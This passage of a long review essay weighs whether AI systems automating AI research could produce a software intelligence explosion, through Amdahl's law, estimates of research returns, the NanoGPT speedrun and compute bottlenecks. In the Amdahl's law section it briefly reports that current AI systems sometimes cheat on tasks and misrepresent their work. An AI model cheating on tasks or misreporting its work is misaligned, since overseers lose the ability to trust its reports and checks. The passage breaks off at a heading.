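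Ord's theorem therefore does little to weaken the hypothesis. Generation time still limits how fast a finite burst can be, because the pace depends on how many rounds fit into a year and how much each one adds. Suppose a round now takes three months and doubles capability. If only the length of a round changed, each would have to take about nine days for progress to be ten times as fast. If a round could not take less than a month, each would have to multiply capability by about ten to reach the same pace.

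Long training runs could thus lead to larger jumps between successive models. Ord warns that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harms of systems with intermediate abilities. He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He does not estimate how low the floor might be, but these reports would be one way to find out.

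### Two delays at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic decided to slow the feedback loop in which its models help build better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, announced two measures and proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The company also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted it.

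The 14-day wait adds time to every generation, but the total delay is smaller than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the wait as inadequate and assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

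The AI Futures Project's estimates are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In the project's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

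The figure is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they have, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company loses only the extra speed that the next model would have given its research during those six weeks.

As a rough calculation, suppose that pretraining delays the next model by six weeks, and that research would go 6% faster with that model than with the present one. Six weeks of work with the present model would take 39.6 days with the next one, so the delay sets research back by about two and a half days. If the next model doubled the pace of research, the same delay would set it back by three weeks. A pretraining delay could therefore slow research more late in an explosion, when successive models differ more, than it does now.

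Six weeks can still matter a lot in competition between companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate also covers only the pretraining delay. Rojas reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to projects that include alignment, which could slow capabilities research directly.

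The AI Futures Project expects much more from restricting the research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving compute from capabilities research to uses such as safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

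## Partial automation and the tasks AI cannot yet do

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI does all of AI research. Until it can, people do part of the work, and even a small human share can hold back the rest.

A team might wonder whether a model would learn more from the same data in a different order. The team has to decide whether the question is worth asking, design an experiment, write the code, run it and fix whatever breaks. If the score improves, the team has to work out whether the method is better or the result was luck, then decide whether to risk the method on a large training run. Each step needs the result of the one before, so faster coding does little for a team that spends most of its time deciding what to try.

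AI has taken over the middle of this sequence faster than the beginning and end. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, coding agents at OpenAI write code and run experiments, while people set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. This division of labour is only a rough guide to what AI can do, since a company may want people to make these decisions even when AI could.

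### Why a tenth of the work can limit the whole

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly. Ten hours remain, so the researcher can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. The speed-up stays at ten however much better the AI gets at its own tasks. If AI does 99 of the hours, one hour remains and the limit is a hundredfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a rule about programs that can only partly run on many processors at once. If p is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

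speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In practice s is finite, partly because people have to check the results. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If checking the 90 hours of automated work takes nine hours, the project takes 19 hours and the speed-up is about 5.3. The maximum speed-up is lower when a smaller share of the work is automated. Automating 26%, the figure Anthropic gave for August 2026, allows a speed-up of at most 1.35, not counting any help AI gives with the other 74%.

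If λ is 0.70, ten times as much research speeds up progress only about fivefold, because some of the effort is duplicated. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. A fixed limit therefore allows a burst of progress but not self-sustaining acceleration.

### What raises the limit

The tenfold figure already assumes that people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the tasks that remain. If ten specialists each do a tenth of the work and AI replaces nine of them, the last one works no faster than before. Output rises tenfold only if the other nine can do the remaining job as well as the tenth, which is doubtful if that job is choosing the lab's research questions.

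Research can also shift towards methods that need less of the scarce work. A team with too few people able to pick the best of twenty ideas might have AI test all twenty, at the price of more compute. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures this flexibility. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise by at most a factor of

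(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, nothing can replace a missing task and the formula reduces to the tenfold and hundredfold limits.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

Tadepalli's main assumption, a σ of 0.61, comes from an Epoch AI model of automation in the whole economy. That value could be badly wrong for AI research, and the paper's simulations vary it from 0 to 0.83. With a finite workforce, the rise also falls far short of the larger limits. With 90% of tasks automated, σ at 0.61 and AI labour equal to a hundred times the human staff, the same model gives a rise of about 68-fold.

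The limit rises fastest when AI learns to do more of the tasks. In the 17-month example, research effort has to grow by about 65% with each doubling of software quality to keep progress steady. If σ is 0, the human share of tasks has to fall from 10% to about 6% during the first doubling, and to less than 4% during the next. If σ is 0.61, a fall from 10% to about 8% is enough for the first doubling. Acceleration requires the human share to fall faster, and enough AI labour to do the newly automated work.

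Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. The estimate gauges the mix of short and long tasks in research work from how long skilled people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Two doublings would reduce a human share of 10% to 4% and then 1.6%, raising the strict limit from tenfold to about 25-fold and then 62-fold. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Software accounts for a little under half of that growth, so if chips stayed fixed and software progress continued at the same pace, each doubling would take more than nine months.

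In Tadepalli's simulations, human-only tasks are the sole obstacle to an explosion in 7% of draws, while slow efficiency gains are the sole obstacle in 37%. This result relies on the assumption that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. A senior researcher might need five minutes to choose between two methods for a three-month training run. In the model, that decision is one of the easiest tasks in the company, though it may be among the last that AI can do well.

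### Explosive growth before full automation

An explosion might not require full automation if AI speeds up several parts of the economy at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others. Better software and chips increase the supply of AI workers, which then improve software and chips further. AI workers also raise economic output, some of which pays for more research and computers. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

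Whether partial automation leads to explosive growth depends on three things: labour's share of the economy, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double long-run growth. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

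The 13% threshold assumes that σ is 1, in which case each doubling of the AI workforce raises a sector's combined labour by about 9%, however many AI workers it already has. The gains therefore have no ceiling, unlike under Amdahl's law, where automating 13% of the work speeds it up by at most 15%. With σ below 1, each doubling adds less than the last because the human tasks increasingly limit the total.

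Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important in practice. When they account for these bottlenecks, explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. As in Tadepalli's model, how fast the human share of tasks shrinks matters more than how large it is on any given date.

Davidson and colleagues forecast a singularity within six years, after AI has fully automated software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, but their calculation leaves out the bottlenecks. An economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode, and the column describes its conclusion as "a statement about possibility".

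The model's support for the software-only hypothesis is also indirect. Better chips and output reinvested in more chips both contribute to the model's explosion, but the software-only hypothesis rules them out. Without hardware, the model loses the sector where automation has the largest effect. Chan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would constrain progress.

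### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even if every task were automated, there would still be a limit on how many researchers could usefully work at the same time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that research differs from ordinary production. A company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as much, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are no better than one. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

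*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that builds robots. Today's engineers, however many there were, could not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and assumes that research effort is limited by the number of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer. Under this assumption, if automation gave a company 100,000 AI researchers but its tools let only 10,000 of them work usefully in parallel, the other 90,000 would add nothing until the tools improved.

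Growth models normally assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That assumption may have been harmless in the past, when Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. After automation, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the research workforce, the usual results hold. If it lags behind the workforce but outpaces the technology that the research is improving, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly than that, growth might be faster than before but steady. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but r could exceed 1 without one happening.

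AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any one of them. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems are sequential by nature, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next.

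A small experiment illustrates how poor coordination can waste research effort. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory, in which AI agents ran experiments and wrote papers, with three such laboratories working in parallel. The single laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached an accuracy of 78.2%. The three wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8%, and they passed each level of accuracy sooner. Three times the work added 1.6 percentage points, partly because the laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas before they had seen one another's results. The gain may also have been small because the remaining improvements were harder to find.

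Trammell proposes a larger test to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit moves.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies also share the same biases, which could slow research. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and points out that AI could become more intelligent as well as more numerous.

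### Can AI learn research judgement?

People most often expect humans to keep the research tasks that require "taste", a sense of which questions are worth asking, which ideas will work and which results to trust. Cunningham and colleagues give AI's lack of taste as an example of why it might help with only part of the research process, so that a shortage of human labour would still limit the feedback loop. Good taste also saves compute, because a team that picks better ideas runs fewer failed experiments.

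Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested one part of this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked language models which idea had scored better on most of the benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with no training for the task, was right about 52% of the time, close to chance, and other leading models of the time did little better. After the team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, its accuracy rose to 77% on 1,585 new pairs.

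Even this moderate accuracy could be useful to a company with many ideas and few chips. If the system compared eight ideas in a three-round knockout and was right 77% of the time in every match, it would pick the best idea about 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random draw.

The comparison with people is less reliable. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the system was right on 29, while a majority vote of five experts was right on 22, slightly worse than chance. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic after seeing the results, and those experts were right on 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and judged written summaries of other people's ideas. Researchers inside a company may know their own projects far better.

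The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, which suggests it was not simply betting on the newer idea, a shortcut that could work because papers usually report improvements. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects, some of them based on ideas from an AI system. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small models trained for the task matched or beat frontier models. It did not measure whether AI does better research when it uses such predictions to choose among its own ideas.

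These results make it hard to argue that research judgement is beyond AI, but they don't show how well the system would judge ideas in an unfamiliar line of research. It learned from thousands of experiments that people had chosen, run and published, and an unfamiliar line of research has no such record. Picking the better of two ideas is also easier than having a good one, though Chan and colleagues mention an AI pipeline that came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop.

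Newer models also seem to make better suggestions in small experiments. In *research loops*, a test in which agents repeatedly adjust the training of a small language model, GPT-5.5 proposed more effective changes than GPT-5.3 Codex and kept experimenting longer. But runs with a higher rate of successful changes did not always produce a better model, so counting successes can overstate progress.

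AI has not mastered debugging either, though it might seem a more routine skill than taste. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 41 real faults from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them (78%), clearly more than its predecessor but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability in AI self-improvement. If people still had to fix the other nine, and these took as long as the average fault, debugging the whole set could become at most about four and a half times as fast.

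OpenAI chose debugging partly because it expects AI to improve at it early, since the work often involves searching through a lot of information but does not require building anything new. The nine failures in 41 therefore suggest that AI may also struggle with the harder parts of research, although the score may soon improve. OpenAI also reports that Astra beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip, but cautions that this does not show that Astra can design and operate frontier training runs. Testing this directly would be very expensive, because checking a single decision could require a full-scale training run.

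## What the record of past software progress shows

The value of r determines whether progress would speed up after full automation, and researchers have so far estimated it from the history of human research. They measure how fast software improved in some field of AI and how fast the research effort behind it grew, then look for values of λ and β that fit both. Most central estimates of r are above 1. But AI companies kept buying more compute throughout the period, which may explain some of the gains attributed to researchers.

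### From paper counts to a value of r

Researchers usually measure software progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If the requirement falls by two-thirds in a year, software has become three times as efficient. Research effort is harder to measure, so they often use the number of papers or authors in a field as a proxy. If efficiency doubles twice while the number of papers doubles once, r is 2.

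In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using paper counts from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Because they had only one average rate of software progress for each field, they used a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

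The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, where progress would slow down.

A single average rate can determine the ratio of λ to β but barely constrains either exponent alone. The fitted λ can therefore be implausibly high, as in the 17-month example. Ho and Whitfill consider the separate exponents unreliable but hope the ratio is more reliable.

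Paper counts also miss ideas that cross from one field to another. Residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, are standard in language models but owe a great deal to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025:

r = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of software efficiency, compute and staff. The weight ε is the percentage by which research output rises when compute rises by 1%, and they estimate it at about 0.67 from the company's spending. Each year, efficiency roughly tripled, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff grew about 2.3-fold. The equivalent continuous growth rates are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, which give an r of about 0.96.

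All these figures come from research done while the supply of chips was growing. If only the workforce grew, research output would rise more slowly, and Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate of r should then be divided by three. This lowers the estimates based on papers to between 0.4 and 0.6. The size of the reduction depends on how easily additional researchers can substitute for compute in experiments, which cannot be measured by counting papers.

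### How fast software has improved

The other half of the calculation is no more certain. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho collected estimates of how fast pretraining has become more efficient. The estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars.

One common method draws a line through the few models that reached the same score in different years, and so few points can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would rise more than 200 million-fold in a year. More complex statistical methods have assumed that every company had equally good software on any given date, which is false.

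Ho's best guess is that software improves tenfold each year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The published estimate of r for language models was based on a threefold yearly gain. Ho expects the faster rate to raise r several-fold, but under steady growth it would only roughly double r, from 1.9 to about 4, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Even this may overstate r, since software progress may have sped up only recently, while the data on research effort cover earlier years.

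If r was 1.9 and efficiency tripled every year, research effort grew about 1.8-fold a year. If researchers actually produced efficiency gains of less than 1.8-fold a year, r would be below 1.

Ho has reason to suspect that the gains were smaller than tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. Better training data probably explains part of it, but some of the savings from better data depend on compute spent elsewhere. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, by learning from BERT's outputs. An estimate that leaves out the compute used to train BERT counts the whole saving as software progress.

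### Gains that grew with the computers

Some algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed tenfold in small runs and a hundredfold in runs a thousand times larger. As companies scale up from the small runs to the large ones, the measured efficiency of their software rises another tenfold without any further invention. Ordinary estimates of r count this increase as a result of research, but it would not happen on a fixed stock of chips.

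Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of the historical gain was of this kind. They started with an earlier estimate that language-model pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then took a small modern transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

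Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, previously the leading type of language network, they improved it 7.9-fold at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so this method overstates the combined effect of individual innovations.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Training on more data relative to the size of the model cut it another 3.7-fold at that scale, and everything else they counted cut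 it 2.6-fold.

The total improvement is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose benefits depend on the size of the run. In runs of 10¹⁶ calculations, far below the frontier, the total might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which would be slower than the improvement in hardware.

The measured rate of software progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that share the same improved design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM trained with the same amount of compute, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because the improved design is twice as efficient at every size. Estimating r with the LSTM as the baseline would therefore show rapid software progress even though the software had not changed.

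The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It is also sensitive to how well the LSTMs performed, and nobody has spent years tuning them as researchers have tuned transformers. The experiments did not cover data quality or post-training. The study could also err in the other direction, because it assumes a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with scale.

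A group at the University of Chicago's XLab had already reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Josephson (2025) recounts in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the group followed several families of language models from about 2017 and sorted their innovations by whether they helped in small models or only in large ones. The group then tested some of these innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that seemed to work at any size together reduced the compute needed for training about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a large model needs, saved no training compute at that size.

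Josephson estimates that the transformer gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain when compute is plentiful, and suggests that innovations needing large compute account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The transformer figure came from earlier literature, and the group sorted innovations partly by which models had adopted them. Nearly all the large compute-dependent gains it found came from the transformer and its derivatives. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute most of their total to the transformer. The two studies agree, but both largely measure the effect of one innovation, and the next big advance might not resemble it.

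Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress did not slow as frontier-sized runs became rarer. Josephson replies that even small experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale. DeepSeek-V3 provides some evidence for both views. Its final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 30.8 million on more powerful chips, so better software can replace a great deal of hardware. But the techniques that mattered most to DeepSeek work best at large scale.

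### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is the closest thing to a history of software progress on fixed hardware. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until its errors in predicting web text fall to a set level. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run becomes the record. Each new record usually builds on the previous one's code.

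METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, classified all 77 records set in the NanoGPT training contest between May 2024 and March 2026 by how original each idea was and where it came from. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain on identical chips. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest for 1.6. Much of the gain therefore came from catching up with a wider field whose own computing power was growing.

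The 31-fold gain in under two years gives a misleading rate because the contest began from a 2024 reconstruction of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the early records came from applying what researchers had learned since 2019. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the improvement over all seven years and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Because the contest fixes the training data, Gundlach adds a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, which raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

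The table shows the language-model estimate of r under each of these rates. It holds the growth of research effort at 1.8-fold a year, the figure implied by the original estimate, although the rates cover different periods.

| Yearly rate of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 4.0 |
| Rate behind the published estimate | 3× | 1.9 |
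| Speedrun, with an allowance for data | 2.2× | 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with compute growing as it did | 2.1× | 1.3 |
| Speedrun, with data fixed | 1.6× | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ calculations | 1.3× | 0.5 |

Both rates below the threshold come from small models on fixed compute. Whether r is above 1 also depends on whether data counts as software. It does in the usual definition of the hypothesis, and AI systems could help improve the data by filtering text, checking answers and writing practice problems.

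The speedrun also provides rare data on how much work each improvement takes. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of human labour, and that this stayed roughly constant while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If ideas had been getting harder to find, the hours should have risen. Taken literally, the result implies that β is near zero and r is far above 1.

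METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The steady period began only after contestants had used up most of the techniques they could borrow, and before then a 1% gain had taken less than a tenth as much time. The figure of 16 hours comes from interviews with two leading contributors about six records, and from an AI model's estimates for the rest. The model's estimates matched the contributors' figures only weakly. The 16-hour figure also leaves out the time other researchers spent on the papers behind some of the records.

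The same contributors told METR that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If frontier research were like this, a fixed stock of chips would matter much less than the XLab and Gundlach studies suggest. There is some evidence that small experiments can produce ideas for large models. Muon, a training algorithm invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the other tricks are unlikely to scale.

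### What AI has added to the speedrun

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of them as a deep idea, though one agent noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Recent human records were not clearly deeper. It is unclear how much the human partners directed the work, or how many attempts failed.

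METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve, without help, on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up on retesting. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, as much as one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of these two models' ideas good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

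Agents have done better in a separate track, where contestants try to reduce the number of training steps by changing only the training algorithm and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat the human record of 2,990 steps in May, with Opus reaching 2,930. They needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, far more compute than the two human contributors had used in the main contest. In a later test by Prime Intellect, agents started from 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap.

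The results show rapid improvement from one generation of models to the next, at least on a problem with a clear score and tests that need little compute. They are weaker evidence about r, because agents that find the same improvements by running many more experiments would add less to progress on a fixed stock of chips than their scores imply.

### What the estimates leave out

Several omissions make r look too low. The threefold rate behind the published estimate covers only pretraining, yet much recent progress has come from later stages. In Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have improved them. Earlier post-training techniques were typically each equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute. Counting these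 gains would raise r unless the research effort behind them had grown just as fast.

Part of the gain from reasoning models comes from using more compute for each answer. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to run fewer AI researchers if it wanted each one to think longer.

The measure of effort may also overstate growth. OpenAI has drawn on academic research, and Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the company's. Including academia would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise the estimate of r. Paper counts could overstate or understate growth, since Chan and colleagues point out that neighbouring fields may have grown faster or slower than the ones counted.

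Efficiency is also a poor measure of work that makes larger models possible. In Gundlach's analysis of the speedrun, almost all the gains came from doing fewer calculations, and better use of the chips added only about 10%. Techniques that spread a model across thousands of chips, or fit it into their memory, let developers train systems they could not otherwise have built, but a contest run at a fixed size does not measure that benefit.

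### If the chips stopped multiplying

If hardware growth halted, the gains that depend on scale would remain. Companies would keep their existing data centres, where the transformer would still have its full advantage. That advantage would stop growing automatically each year, and progress would then depend on finding new algorithms that work better at the scale already available.

Forethought argues that past progress could overstate or understate how fast software would improve on fixed hardware. If most past progress came from scaling up a few algorithms, software should improve more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. But each level of compute may open up a new set of useful algorithms. A company with a very large but fixed amount of compute might have many of these left to find, and past discoveries on smaller computers would be a poor guide to how many.

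More compute also makes good algorithms easier to recognise. Forethought gives the example of a badly built transformer, which would still obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. In a small experiment, its flaws could hide its advantage. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run large tests, but each would use compute that could have run many smaller ones.

Further analysis of the historical data probably won't settle how much this matters, because research effort and compute rose together, with no long period in which one grew without the other. Ho and Whitfill propose separating their effects by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the chips found improvements almost as quickly, and those improvements also worked in large models, the historical estimates of r would be a reasonable guide to progress on fixed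 hardware. The estimates would be much too high if those teams found only a tenth as many improvements.

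## Company data on whether researchers can replace compute

Economists have studied how AI companies divide their money between researchers and compute, because randomly assigning chips to research teams would be expensive. They want to know whether a company with a fixed stock of chips and a vast supply of AI researchers would run out of compute to test its ideas. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this possible bottleneck the best objection to the hypothesis.

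Careful planning can get more out of each test, but only up to a point. Beyond that, each improvement takes more tests than the last, and progress slows no matter how many researchers are waiting.

People who do this work tend to agree that compute would be the main constraint. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a total of 900 times as much research labour. Most said the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. The scenario was generous because compute kept growing at its usual rate and the company had extra chips to run the copies.

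OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute "another gating factor for progress" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and similar work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

### A production function with a ceiling

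Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all measured as multiples of today's level. The weight α (between 0 and 1) is the importance of compute relative to labour. ρ (rho) determines how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

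When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so if compute stays at 1, the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ). Davidson's example has equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however clever, would make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. At a ρ of exactly 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

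| Research labour (today = 1) | Pace at ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | Pace at ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | Pace at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The −0.4 estimate comes from a study of American manufacturing plants. Epoch AI researchers used it to argue that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to 100. Davidson thinks the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would not block the early stages of an explosion but could well block the later ones. The difference between the two ends of that range grows as labour increases. With a thousand times today's labour, research would go 10 times as fast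 as today at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0.

The five interviewees' guesses, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour, also fit the formula. With equal weights, they correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, which is below 1.

### What four AI companies bought

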